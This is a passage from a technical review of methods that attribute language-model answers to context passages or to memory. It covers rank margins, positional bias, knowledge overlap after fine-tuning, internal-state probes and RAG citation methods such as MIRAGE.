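If a highlight reflects the model's use of the passage, the passage's tokens should rank higher when the answer came from the passage than when it came from memory. Rank 1 is the most important, so the margin is

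$$\Delta = \text{Rank}(\text{memory answers}) - \text{Rank}(\text{context answers}),$$

where each term is the average rank of the passage's top tokens in that group of cases. If the averages are 3.5 and 2.5, the margin is 1. A margin of zero means that the ranks do not separate the groups.

With two passages, ranks can be compared across cases or within a single case. The across-case comparison sets the first passage's rank when the model used it against its rank when the model used the other passage. The within-case comparison checks whether the passage the model used outranks the one it didn't use. Only the within-case comparison can expose a method's fixed preference for one position. If a method always ranks the later passage higher by the same amount, that amount cancels out in the across-case comparison.

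#### Predicting the source from the scores

Sun and colleagues also measured how well the five highest scores in each passage predict the source of the answer. Normalised mutual information is the share of the uncertainty about the source that the scores remove:

$$\text{NMI} = \frac{H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)}{H(Y)}.$$

$Y$ is the source, $X$ is the list of scores, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If half the answers come from the context and half from memory, the uncertainty is 1 bit. To estimate the uncertainty that remains once the scores are known, Sun and colleagues find the five cases with the most similar scores and check how mixed their sources are. If four of the five share a source, the remaining uncertainty is 0.72 bits, so the scores have reduced the uncertainty by 28%.

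The second measure, description length, uses a small classifier that trains on one batch of cases at a time and predicts the sources in each new batch before learning them. Each prediction adds $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the classifier gave to the true source. That is 1 bit for a probability of 0.5 and 0.32 bits for 0.8. A low average means that the classifier can predict the source from the scores and needs few examples to learn to do so. The average also depends on how often each source occurs. If 90% of answers come from the context, a classifier that ignores the highlights and always gives "context" a probability of 0.9 averages only 0.47 bits.

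Both measures use the sizes of the scores, not the highlighted words. A method whose scores were lowest when the model used the passage would still do well on both. The measures show how much information the scores contain, which may be more than a person could get from the highlight.

#### Finding the answer token

For answers copied from a passage, Sun and colleagues recorded the answer token's rank in each case and averaged the reciprocals. If "Ankara" ranks first in one case, second in another and tenth in a third, the mean reciprocal rank is $(1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3 \approx 0.53$.

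### Did the model use the context, and which passage?

The main results for predicting the source are below. The table leaves out figures that the paper does not state.

| Share of uncertainty removed | One conflicting passage | Two passages |
|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 19.8% | 17.9% |
| MechLight | 16.5% | 24.9% |
| Integrated gradients | about 9% | |
| Attention | about 9% | |

With one conflicting passage, feature ablation was usually best, but its results varied widely between models and datasets. The 19.8% figure applies to about half of the combinations. MechLight's results varied less, and it more often had a positive rank margin. Integrated gradients and attention had margins close to zero. All four methods did better when the passage was irrelevant, and in that case MechLight did better than ablation. With two passages, MechLight did best and ablation came second, while the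 other two methods again left most of the uncertainty unresolved.

These percentages should not be taken at face value, because most of any five neighbouring cases will often share the same source by chance, just as five coin tosses often land mostly on one side. If the sources were equally common and the scores uninformative, the average uncertainty within such groups would be about 0.83 bits instead of 1. Uninformative scores would therefore seem to remove 17% of the uncertainty, slightly more than MechLight's 16.5% for one conflicting passage. The 9% for integrated gradients and attention is lower than uninformative scores should produce, so the actual calculation probably differed from the published description.

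The description length doesn't have this bias, and Sun and colleagues report that it followed similar trends, so the ranking of the methods is more trustworthy than the percentages. Repeating the calculation with shuffled source labels would show what score an uninformative highlight gets.

### Position and length

No method ranked the used passage above the unused one in every combination of model and dataset. On the longer datasets, MechLight and attention tended to favour the first passage, even when the answer came from the second. Feature ablation and integrated gradients tended to favour the second passage, which is closer to the question. When Sun and colleagues swapped the passages, these methods still favoured the same positions.

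This is a serious fault for a user with two retrieved documents, because a highlight in the first document might mean that the model used it, or only that the method tends to highlight whatever comes first.

The bias may come partly from the models, which can respond more strongly to evidence in some positions than in others. Sun and colleagues saw the strongest effects in the Pythia models. But all four methods explained the same models on the same inputs, and their biases were in opposite directions. The models alone can't account for that, so at least some of the methods must add their own bias.

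Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) support this in *Explanation Bias is a Product* with an experiment on random data. They trained two small classifiers, BERT and ModernBERT, on random sequences of 20 tokens with random labels. No position carried information about the label, so an unbiased explanation method should have ranked each position highest equally often. Instead, they found systematic patterns for every combination of classifier, method and dataset. On ModernBERT, a plain gradient method strongly favoured the first token, while integrated gradients was more even across positions but favoured full stops over commas.

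The patterns also changed with the random seed used in training, and Kamp and colleagues conclude that bias can come from the method, the model or the seed. A user therefore can't measure the bias of integrated gradients once and subtract it. The method spread attribution fairly evenly on ModernBERT but favoured later passages in the context experiments.

The attention-based methods may favour early text because language models give high attention weights to the first tokens of an input regardless of their meaning, a 2023 finding that Kamp and colleagues cite. In the two-passage tests, those tokens are at or near the start of the first passage.

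However, a fixed position preference doesn't explain all of ablation's errors. On the long datasets, when the answer came from the first passage, ablation often had large negative margins in the comparison between groups. Sun and colleagues suggest the likely cause is a preference for the later passage, but a fixed preference would cancel out in this comparison and leave a margin of zero. Either ablation's preference varied with the answer, or something else was wrong.

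Accuracy generally fell on the longer datasets, most of all for ablation. Sun and colleagues suspect that ablation needs too many single-token tests to work well there. In her thesis, which includes the paper as a chapter, Sun adds that replacing a token can make the input unnatural, and that when many tokens have almost equal effects, small fluctuations determine which ones rank in the top five. Repetition could also contribute, since ablation, like other leave-one-out methods, has trouble with repeated information.

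The effect of length is harder to isolate than the effect of position, because the long datasets also contain different questions and more varied writing than World Capital, where each passage is a single formulaic sentence. Adding neutral sentences to the same passage would test length separately. The longest pairs of passages contain only about 1,400 characters, so the results show that the methods already struggle with a couple of paragraphs but don't show how much worse they get on a full document.

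### Finding the exact word

MechLight was also best at ranking the answer token, and integrated gradients came second.

| Mean reciprocal rank | One conflicting passage | Two conflicting passages |
|---|---|---|
| MechLight | 0.345 (median) | 0.526 (average) |
| Integrated gradients | 0.310 (median) | 0.436 (average) |
| Feature ablation | 0.175 (median) | Highly variable |
| Attention | 0.147 (average) | 0.162 (average) |

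The paper switches between medians and averages, both taken across combinations of model and dataset, so the table does not show that adding a second passage made the answer easier to find. All methods scored slightly lower with one irrelevant and one conflicting passage than with two conflicting passages.

Sun and colleagues take the one-passage figures for MechLight and integrated gradients to mean that these methods often rank the answer among the top three tokens. The average alone doesn't show this, because a method that ranked the answer first in a third of cases and hundredth in the rest would score 0.34, even though most of its highlights would be useless.

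Integrated gradients ranked the answer token fairly high but gave little indication of whether the answer came from the passage. Both results can hold because the reciprocal rank covers only cases where the model copied from the passage. A method that marked "Ankara" in all of these cases would get a perfect score. But if it also marked "Ankara" when the model answered "Newport", a user could not tell from the marking whether the model had copied its answer from the passage.

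On ConflictQA, all the methods had difficulty getting the answer into the top ten. Length had a different effect for irrelevant passages, where scores were lower on the short datasets and slightly higher on the long ones.

Sun and colleagues read 50 failures from each dataset to see what the methods highlighted instead of the answer. In each failure, the model had copied its answer from a conflicting passage, but the answer was not among the five highlighted tokens.

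- In about a third of the failures on the short datasets, the highlight marked punctuation or stock words such as "The" and "Fact:".
- In about half of the ConflictQA failures and a third of the Fakepedia ones, it marked names or descriptions near the answer. For the answer "Dore Schary", it marked words from the preceding description, "Veteran producer and studio head".
- In about half of the failures on World Capital and ConflictQA, and a quarter on the other two datasets, it marked parts of the question.

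Some of the near misses may be more accurate than they look. These models process text from left to right, so the internal representation of a word can carry information about earlier words. An attention head could pick up "Ankara" from the comma after it, and a highlight on the comma would then correctly show where that head attended. This reasoning doesn't apply to the description of Dore Schary, which comes before the name. Even where it applies, it doesn't help the user, who sees only a highlighted comma.

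### Comparison with perturbation-based scores

Sun and colleagues also calculated comprehensiveness and sufficiency for the four methods, but their remarks about the results conflict. For single passages, they are surprised that integrated gradients and attention reveal so little, since both do well on faithfulness tests. For two passages, they take the success of ablation and MechLight as support for a link between faithfulness and usefulness.

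Their results cover Qwen2.5-7B and Pythia-6.9B on World Capital and Fakepedia, with one or two conflicting passages. This gives eight comparisons for each score.

| Method | Best comprehensiveness | Best sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 3 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Attention | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| MechLight | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

The comprehensiveness results don't support the link. MechLight ranked third or last on comprehensiveness in every comparison, although it was the best method overall at revealing the source. Attention had the best comprehensiveness in three of the four comparisons for Qwen2.5-7B and the worst in all four for Pythia-6.9B. Someone who used this score to choose a method for the Qwen model would usually have picked one that reveals little about where the answer came from.

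The sufficiency results fit the link better, since either MechLight or ablation scored best in seven of the eight comparisons. But the margins are small. On Fakepedia with two passages, MechLight scored 2283.02 on Qwen2.5-7B, just beating integrated gradients at 2283.39. In the same setting, MechLight came last on Pythia-6.9B.

These scores also seem too large for their formula, which defines them as average falls in the log-probability of the answer. By that definition, one of the smaller comprehensiveness scores, 122.7, would mean that masking a few tokens divided the answer's probability by about $10^{53}$. The scores must be on some other scale, so only comparisons between methods in the same test are safe. It is also hard to say that any method scored "high", because there are no random highlights to compare with.

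Even without these problems, we shouldn't expect the two kinds of test to agree fully. The answer "Ankara" depends on the question as well as the passage. Masking "Newport County" in the question could make "Ankara" much less likely, so a highlight on the club's name could score well on comprehensiveness. That highlight would faithfully identify something the answer depended on, but it would not show whether the answer came from the passage or from memory.

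### How much the answer proves

The design's main advantage is that nobody has to judge whether a highlight looks right, because the labels come from the model's behaviour. The labels for answers copied from a passage are very reliable.

Labels for answers from memory are less reliable. A model that still answers "Newport" may have ignored the passage, or the passage may have made "Newport" less likely without changing the answer. In the second case, a highlight on "Ankara" could be accurate, for instance if it shows that the word made the answer less likely, but the test would count it as evidence of poor separation.

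In the paper's own example, the conflicting passage describes the club as "based in Newport, Wales" before placing the headquarters in Ankara. The question also contains "Newport" as part of the club's name. A model that answers "Newport" could have copied the word from either place instead of recalling it. The filter should have removed passages that give away the remembered answer, but it may have missed this one, and the paper does not report how many others it missed.

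Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, object to conflict tests more generally. When the model's memory and the context disagree, the answer shows which one the model followed, which mixes up where knowledge came from with how the model resolves a conflict. Their alternative, AttriWiki, leaves only one source available. They ask a model to name something from a Wikipedia article without showing it the article, using three different prompts. If the model succeeds on any prompt, they delete the name from the passage, so the model has to rely on memory. If it fails on all three, they leave the name in, so the model has to read it.

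Brink and colleagues trained small classifiers to recognise the source of an answer from the model's internal states, using 24,000 to 27,000 such examples for each of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The best version reached an F1 score of about 0.95 to 0.96. A classifier given just the text reached 0.65 to 0.68, so the wording only partly indicates the source.

AttriWiki avoids conflicts, but the name is always in the passage for one group and always missing for the other, so a classifier might detect whether the name is present rather than whether the model used it. The groups also contain different facts, since models remember famous things more often than obscure ones. The conflict tests have this second problem too when they compare answers from memory with answers from context. Comparing two passages within the same case avoids it.

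The secure labels are still valid despite this objection, because an answer of "Ankara" came from the passage even if the model first had to resolve a conflict between the passage and its memory. But a highlight method that works when the context overrides the model's memory may work less well when the context supplies a fact missing from that memory.

#### MechLight's advantage

All four methods take the answer to be explained as input, but only MechLight also takes the rival answer. When the model answers from the context, MechLight selects the head that most favours the context's answer over the remembered one. When the model answers from memory, it selects the head that most favours the remembered answer over the context's. The source label therefore helps determine the scores that are supposed to reveal the source.

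Suppose a model has one head that always attends to the passage and another that always attends to the question, whatever the model answers. If MechLight selects the first head for answers from the context and the second for answers from memory, its scores will separate the two groups perfectly. That separation would come entirely from the choice of head, because neither head's attention changes with the source of the answer.

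The real result is probably more meaningful than this, because the chosen head does contribute to the answer. But the comparison is unfair to methods that are not given the rival answer. Feature ablation and integrated gradients could easily use the same information by explaining the difference between the two answers' scores instead of the score of one answer. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether MechLight's lead comes from its attention heads or from its use of the rival answer.

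In ordinary use, someone would also have to identify the competing answer. With one passage, they could use the answer the model gives without context. With two, they would need to know which answer the other passage offers, which is easy in a constructed test and harder in a real document.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge two further limits of MechLight. It measures what an attention head adds directly to the answer's score, but later layers may cancel that contribution. It also shows the attention of only one head, when the model may have combined information from many.

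#### Models and answers outside the test

The largest model Sun and colleagues tested had about seven billion parameters, and they leave instruction-tuned and much larger models for later work. Larger models may spread the use of context over more components, so one attention head would be a less complete explanation. Instructions could also change how strongly a model relies on a document rather than its memory.

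The answers were short, and the methods explained only the first token of each. If a model splits "Ankara" into "An" and "kara", the highlight explains "An", which could also begin other names. Sun suggests this is another reason ablation's results were unstable. A long answer would need scores for many tokens and a way to combine them, and an answer with written reasoning would need highlights for each step.

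Every case also has one dominant source. If the model needed to combine two passages, a good highlight would mark both, and the present measures would penalise it for not favouring one passage. Sun and colleagues propose replacing the single correct passage with a set, provided the passages the model needed can first be identified.

The largest gap is that the labels depend on the passage contradicting what the model already knows, so they do not cover passages that agree with it. Trinh and colleagues study passages that agree, where MechLight would have no rival answer to subtract.

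## When the model already knows what the context says

Suppose a model gives the answer "Berlin" a probability of 0.95 without a passage and 0.97 with a passage that states it. Removing the passage lowers the answer's log-probability by $\ln(0.97/0.95) \approx 0.02$. For a model that never learned the fact, the probabilities might be 0.10 and 0.97, and removing the passage would lower the log-probability by 2.27. The passage states the answer equally clearly in both cases, but its score is about a hundred times lower for the model that already knows the answer.

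A passage about the weather would also score close to zero, so a low score doesn't show whether a passage is irrelevant or repeats something the model already knows. Logits, which ContextCite uses, magnify the effect of the redundant passage to 0.53, but they magnify accidental changes in the same way.

An empty context may also be the wrong baseline. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which Cheng and colleagues tested six models by adding text to questions the models could answer from memory. The models disregarded the remembered answer in over 60% of cases, whether or not the text was relevant. For example, a model that gives "Berlin" a probability of 0.95 with no context might give it only 0.60 after a passage about medieval poetry. Against that baseline, the relevant passage adds 0.37 instead of 0.02. This comparison is more realistic for a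 retrieval system that always supplies some text.

### Teaching a model the passages

To study overlap directly, researchers need to know what a model has learned, but few developers publish their training data. In July 2026, Trinh and colleagues addressed this by adding the knowledge themselves. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B on one collection of cybersecurity documents and held out a second. For each of 1,987 multiple-choice questions from WMDP, an existing benchmark, they retrieved three passages from each collection. GPT-4o helped choose the most relevant passages and joined the three learned and three new ones, in random order, into one readable document that served as the context.

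Fine-tuning raised no-context accuracy from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3 8B. The models clearly learned something, but perhaps not the content of the learned passages. According to one definition in the paper, the questions and their correct answers also came from the training set. If the models trained on the questions themselves, they could have memorised the answers, and the new passages would be just as redundant as the learned ones.

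Trinh and colleagues applied four attribution methods to these contexts: ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM, which remove parts of the context, and TokenShapley, which compares internal representations.

### The four scores

The base-model context attribution score (BCS) measures whether a method's top $k$ passages are enough for the original model to answer correctly, and whether the model needs them. It uses accuracy instead of the probability of a response:

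$$\text{utility} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{top-}k\text{ only}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{no context}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{full}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{no context}}}, \qquad \text{removal impact} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{full}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{top-}k\text{ removed}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{full}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{no context}}}$$

$$\text{BCS} = \sqrt{\text{utility} \times \text{removal impact}}$$

Suppose accuracy is 40% without context, 60% with all six passages, 55% with the top passage alone and 50% when only that passage is missing. The utility is 15/20 = 0.75, the removal impact is 10/20 = 0.50, and the BCS is about 0.61.

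Cross-model context attribution consistency (CAC) compares a method's ranking of the passages before and after fine-tuning. It uses rank-biased overlap, a standard measure that gives more weight to the top of a ranking:

$$\text{CAC} = (1 - \rho)\sum_{d \geq 1} \rho^{\,d-1} A_d,$$

where $A_d$ is the proportion of the top $d$ passages that the two rankings share. Trinh and colleagues set $\rho$ to 0.5, so first place alone accounts for half of the score. If the rankings are identical except that the top two passages have swapped places, the score falls from 1 to 0.5.

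The attribution preservation score (APS) combines these two by taking their harmonic mean:

$$\text{APS} = \frac{2 \times \text{BCS} \times \text{CAC}}{\text{BCS} + \text{CAC}}$$

A method does well only if it scores high on both measures, because one that ranked the passages wrongly in the same way each time would still be perfectly consistent.

Source separation precision (SSP) is the proportion of passages that a method correctly labels as learned or new. It covers only questions that the fine-tuned model answers correctly without context and the original model does not. Guessing would score 0.5.

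### What they found

Ranking consistency ranged from 0.34 to 0.56 across all methods and models, while two random orderings of six passages would score about 0.33 on average. AttriBoT and TracLLM both scored 0.34 on Qwen3 8B, so their rankings after fine-tuning were almost unrelated to their earlier ones. ContextCite on Qwen3 32B scored highest, at 0.56.

Source labelling was close to chance throughout. TokenShapley did best, with 0.52 on Llama.

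The new scores also ranked the methods differently than the log-probability drop and the linear datamodeling score (LDS) did. The results for Qwen3 8B, which use $k = 3$ for BCS and APS, illustrate this.

| Method | CAC | BCS | APS | LDS on TyDi QA | LDS on HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| TokenShapley | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| AttriBoT | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
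| TracLLM | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

TokenShapley ranks last on LDS but first on APS. Trinh and colleagues take such differences as evidence that tests based on probability miss something. They may be right, but they calculated APS on the cybersecurity questions and LDS on other datasets, so some of the difference may come from the data. Calculating every score on the same questions would settle this.

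### How much the scores can bear

BCS divides by the accuracy gained from the full context, which the paper never reports. If this gain is small, a few questions can change the score a lot. The published values suggest that the gain was small on Llama. All 18 values of utility and removal impact for ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM are multiples of one eighth, after rounding. We would expect this if the gain were eight units, because each unit would then change a value by one eighth. The gain might be eight percentage points, if the accuracies were rounded, or a net eight questions.

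TracLLM's results on Llama also look unstable. Its removal impact fell from 0.75 when the test removed its top passage to 0.38 when the test removed the top two. Removing more evidence should normally do more harm, although it could do less if the second passage was misleading. I would not rely on small differences in BCS between methods without knowing the gain and its margin of error.

The consistency score has a different problem. A low value could come from overlap with the model's knowledge, but there are other possible causes:

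- **Noise.** If the fine-tuned model knows the answer, removing any passage may have almost no effect, and tiny fluctuations then decide the order of the six.
- **Different answers.** The paper defines attribution for the response that each model generates. When fine-tuning corrects a wrong answer, the two rankings explain different answers.
- **Fine-tuning in general.** Training on unrelated text might also have changed the rankings. Trinh and colleagues report no such control.

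TokenShapley's results make the last of these more likely. Fine-tuning changed the overall size of its scores only slightly, whereas the other methods' scores shifted lower. TokenShapley never runs the language model with passages missing, so redundancy cannot lower a passage's score the way it does with leave-one-out. Yet its consistency was only 0.42 to 0.46.

#### The source labels

None of the four methods labels passages as learned or new, so Trinh and colleagues added rules for turning attribution scores into labels. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, a passage counts as new if it has at least an equal share of the total positive score, which is one sixth when there are six passages. For ContextCite and TracLLM, they divide each positive score by the highest one to get $r_i$, and count a passage as new if

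$$r_i \geq p_\emptyset\,(1 - r_i),$$

where $p_\emptyset$ measures how well the model can produce the response without context.

Suppose the six scores are 0.020, 0.012, 0.006, 0.004, 0 and 0, and $p_\emptyset$ is 0.95. Both rules label the first two passages as new and the other four as learned. Like PECoRe's relative threshold, they don't depend on the overall size of the scores, so they label at least one passage as new whenever any score is positive.

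Better rules would probably not have helped, because results stayed near chance when Trinh and colleagues tried every possible threshold on Llama and Qwen3 8B. But the test includes only questions that the fine-tuned model can answer without any passage, so a new passage that supports the answer is as unnecessary as a learned one. If a perfectly accurate leave-one-out method gave all six passages a score of zero, the rule would label them all as learned, and the method would score 0.5.

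The labels record which passages were in the fine-tuning data. An attribution score measures a passage's effect on one answer, so there is little reason to expect it to match those labels. A fairer test would use questions that require one fact the model has learned and one that is new to it, so that only the passage with the new fact is necessary.

### Was the redundant passage used?

Trinh and colleagues call attribution scores unfaithful when the model already knows what a passage says. In their example, a passage of documentation correctly states that the function df.append() works in version 1.x of pandas, a programming library. If the model already knows this, the passage gets a low score even though it supports the answer. A system that keeps only high-scoring passages might discard the evidence that a user needs to check the answer. Trinh and colleagues want a method to give the passage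 a high score whether or not the model already knows its content, because the passage carries the same knowledge either way.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues interpret the same behaviour differently. ContextCite is meant to identify the parts of the context that caused a response, so it should not credit a passage if the model would have given the same answer without it, from what it learned in training. They warn that users may find a low score for a supporting passage unintuitive, but they regard it as a consequence of asking about causes instead of support.

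The consistency score treats a passage's contribution as fixed, regardless of what the model has already learned. But a fine-tuned model may answer from memory where the original needed the passage. If it does, a faithful explanation should differ between the two models, and a method with perfect consistency would describe at least one of them incorrectly.

The counterfactual reading can also claim too much. Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.95 without the passage and 0.97 with it. At least three accounts of what happened fit these figures:

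1. The model copied the answer from the passage, but would have recalled it if the passage had been missing.
2. The model recalled the answer, and the passage did almost nothing.
3. The passage and the model's memory both favoured the answer, and either would have been enough.

Philosophers call the first two cases preemption and the third overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates them with two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. If both rocks hit it at once, either alone would have broken it, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause. If Suzy's rock arrives first, it breaks the bottle, but the bottle would still break without it because Billy's rock arrives next.

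A low score therefore correctly indicates that the answer did not depend on the passage, but the model may still have used it. In the first account, the model took its answer from the passage. An explanation of the process should include this, even though removing the passage would barely affect the answer.

Part of the dispute is about what to count as a cause. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) describes overdetermining causes as ones that are not necessary for the effects they contribute to, and argues that the choice of causal theory determines which events qualify. No further measurement can decide which theory to adopt. The choice depends on what the user wants to know:

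| What the user wants to know | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|
| Would the answer change without this passage? | Remove the passage |
| Did the model take the answer from this passage? | Evidence about the model's internal process, since removal alone is not enough |
| Does this passage support the answer? | Compare the passage with the answer, for example with an entailment model |

The worry about discarded evidence concerns the last of these. A system that must keep evidence for its users should test whether each passage supports the answer. This test works equally well when the model answered from memory and cited the passage afterwards.

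Mueller recommends that researchers not only remove a possible cause where it is present but also add it where it is absent and see whether the effect appears. The paper is about components inside a network, such as neurons, but this recommendation also applies to passages. The original models in the cybersecurity experiment make a version of this test possible. If a passage raises the probability of the answer in the original model but not in the fine-tuned one, it is probably redundant for the fine-tuned model. If it has no effect on either, it is more likely to be irrelevant, although the original model may also have known the answer. Comparing the sizes of these effects would make better use of the experiment than comparing rankings. However, ordinary users rarely have a copy of their model that lacks one particular fact.

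### Reading the source from the model's internal states

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal states. In February 2026, Brink and colleagues published the AttriWiki probes, which were trained on examples with only one available source, either the context or memory.

Their main probe uses the internal states at the first token of the answer. If $h_\ell$ is the list of numbers that layer $\ell$ produces at that point, the probe calculates

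$$P(\text{memory}) = \sigma\Big(w \cdot \sum_\ell \alpha_\ell h_\ell + b\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. Training sets the weights $w$, the constant $b$ and the layer weights $\alpha_\ell$, which add up to 1. On Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, this probe had F1 scores of 0.91 to 0.92, compared with about 0.84 for one that used only the final layer. Their best-scoring version reads the states after the model has finished writing the name, but it needs to find the expected name in the answer, so it is less useful for studying mistakes.

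Running the probe takes little extra computation because it uses calculations the model already makes. Each new model needs its own probe, and Brink and colleagues estimate that making one takes about ten hours on one graphics processor, plus a few dollars to prepare the data.

#### New data and misleading passages

Without retraining, the probe was 92% to almost 100% accurate on two other question sets. For SQuAD, the researchers supplied passages and kept only the questions that the model could not answer without them. For WebQuestions, they supplied no passages. These results are weaker evidence than they look, because a classifier that only detected whether there was a passage would get every case right.

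Two further tests address this. When the researchers paired facts the model knew with random passages, the probe still attributed 92% of the answers to memory, so it was not just detecting whether a passage was present. They then used unrelated passages that happened to contain the correct answer. On Llama, the probe's accuracy fell to 72%, and the accuracy of a more complex probe, a small neural network, fell to 54%, close to guessing. The simple probe therefore relies partly on whether the answer appears in the passage, and the complex one seems to rely on this almost entirely.

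Brink and colleagues also tested their probe on conflicts between the context and the model's memory. It reached F1 scores of 0.77 to 0.81, compared with 0.64 to 0.76 for the probe from *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (2024), which was designed for such conflicts. But on facts about companies and their products, which hardly appeared in its training data, the new probe scored only 0.37 for Mistral and did worse than the older probe for Qwen.

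The probe's labels were also somewhat associated with errors. When answering required the model's memory but the probe traced the answer to an irrelevant passage, the risk of a wrong answer was up to about 70% higher. When answering required the passage but the probe traced the answer to memory, the risk was about 30% higher. This suggests that the labels reflect something about how the model reached its answer.

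#### When both sources are available

Brink and colleagues also applied the probe to SQuAD questions that the models could answer from either memory or the passage. The probe attributed 87.1% of the answers to the context, and they conclude that models overwhelmingly rely on the context when either source would suffice.

If so, the first account of the redundant passage would usually be correct, and the model reads the answer but would recall it if necessary. But nobody knows the true source of these answers, so the 87.1% can't be checked. In training, only the context examples contained the answer. A redundant passage contains it too, so the probe might label it "context" even if the model had recalled the answer. In the test with unrelated passages, the probe attributed only about 28% of answers to the context, which suggests that this shortcut explains some of the result but not all of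 it.

The probe also has to choose one source. If both contributed, neither label describes what happened.

### Measuring both sources at once

Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025), in *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*, argue that a single scale running from context to memory cannot represent both contributions, because a point in the middle could mean that both were strong or that both were weak. They instead looked for two directions in a model's internal states, one for each source, by comparing runs in which they told the model to follow only the context, only its memory, or both.

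They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B on four question-answering datasets and measured the two directions as each model wrote an explanation and then an answer. Near the answer, the internal states aligned more with the context direction when context and memory conflicted, and more with the memory direction when they agreed.

This is roughly the opposite of what Brink and colleagues found, though the two studies used different questions and measured at different points in the response. They also defined a source differently. One study trained its probe on cases where only one source was available, while the other derived its two directions largely from instructions about which source to follow. A model whose internal state resembles the one it has when following the instruction "use only your memory" is not necessarily recalling a fact.

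The final calculation also discards some of the information gained by having two directions. Islam and colleagues report memory's share as $p/(c + p)$, where $c$ and $p$ are the strengths of the context and memory signals. The share is 0.5 whether both strengths are 10 or both are 1. A study would have to report $c$ and $p$ separately to distinguish an answer with two strong signals from one with two weak signals.

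### Changing the internal state

Editing internal states can provide stronger evidence than reading them. Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, gave three small models false passages about facts the models knew. The models copied the false answers and almost never gave the remembered ones. The researchers then added a vector to the internal states at the tokens of the false answer. They calculated this vector from the average difference between irrelevant and relevant contexts. On the PopQA question set, the best edits restored the remembered answer in 66% of cases for Gemma 2 2B, about 74% for T5Gemma 2B and 25% for OLMo 2 1B.

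The remembered answers were evidently still available while the models were copying. Preemption requires this, because memory must be able to supply an answer if the passage loses its influence.

However, these experiments all involved conflicts between context and memory, and the edits were forceful. Restoring recall took a vector ten times as strong as the one that induced copying, and in some runs it made the models' text much less fluent. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) adds that even if researchers can change which source a model uses by editing an internal direction, the unedited model may not use that direction to choose. Similarly, probes can detect information that the model doesn't use to produce its answer.

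For passages that agree with memory, a useful next experiment would be to train separate probes on a model before and after it learns a set of facts, then show both versions the same passages. Since the passages would be identical, the presence of the answer in them could not explain a change in the probes' labels from "context" to "memory". Editing the states that the probes rely on would then test whether those states affect the model's answer.

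## Citations to retrieved documents: producing and testing them

A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system searches a collection of documents, passes the best matches to a language model as context, and shows the user an answer with numbered citations. These citations can come from an entailment model that checks the finished answer, from the language model itself, or from measurements of the language model's internal workings.

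An entailment model compares each sentence of the answer with each document and judges whether the document supports the sentence. This works with any language model, but it can only establish support, because the entailment model has no information about how the language model produced the answer. It can also miss sentences that two documents support only in combination.

In self-citation, the prompt tells the language model to write citations as part of its answer. When Qi and colleagues tried this with two models in 2024, Zephyr 7B left 54.5% of its sentences without a citation, and LLaMA 2 7B Chat left 62.4%. Even a model that always follows the format may cite a document for reasons unrelated to how it produced the sentence.

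*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared citations that models write as they answer to citations added or checked afterwards. It found a consistent trade-off between how much of the answer gets a citation and how often the citations are correct.

### From cue–target pairs to sentence citations

MIRAGE, Qi and colleagues' method, takes its citations from model internals. It uses PECoRe's two steps to find the context-sensitive tokens in a sentence and the contextual cues for each one. It then looks up which document each cue came from, and the sentence cites every document that supplied at least one cue:

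$$\text{citations}(s) = \bigcup_{i \in T(s)} \{\text{doc}(c) : c \in K_i\},$$

where $T(s)$ is the set of context-sensitive tokens in sentence $s$, $K_i$ is the set of cues for token $i$, and $\text{doc}(c)$ is the document that contains cue $c$.

Suppose a model writes "The hall opened in 1900 and has two towers", and detection picks out "1900" and "two". The three strongest cues for "1900" are two tokens in document 2 and one in document 4, and all three cues for "two" are in document 5. The sentence then cites documents 2, 4 and 5. A user can also see the token-level version, in which "1900" cites documents 2 and 4 and "two" cites document 5. The sentence-level version doesn't show how much each document contributed, since a document is cited once whether it has one weak cue or ten strong ones.

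The tracing step always selects some cues, so a sentence goes without a citation only if detection picks none of its tokens.

### Agreement with judgements of support

Qi and colleagues first compared MIRAGE with TRUE, an 11-billion-parameter entailment model trained mainly on English. They used 1,144 short answers from XOR-AttriQA, a multilingual dataset with human labels for whether each document supports the answer. They included only answers that the original model reproduced.

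| Method | Average agreement with annotators |
|---|---|
| MIRAGE, threshold calibrated on 142 labelled examples | 86.7% |
| MIRAGE, uncalibrated | 83.4% |
| TRUE, after machine translation into English | 84.2% |
| TRUE, original languages | 68.0% |

MIRAGE therefore does about as well as the entailment model with translation, and it needs neither a second large model nor a translator. But these are raw agreement rates, so a method can score well above 50% just by favouring the more common label.

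Entailment models trained for this task do better than MIRAGE. On all 4,720 test examples, where Qi and colleagues had to force the model to produce the published answers, calibrated MIRAGE agreed with the annotators 86.9% of the time. The best entailment model, a fine-tuned PaLM 2, reached 94.1%. We should expect this, since the labels record whether a document supports an answer, which is what entailment models are trained to judge.

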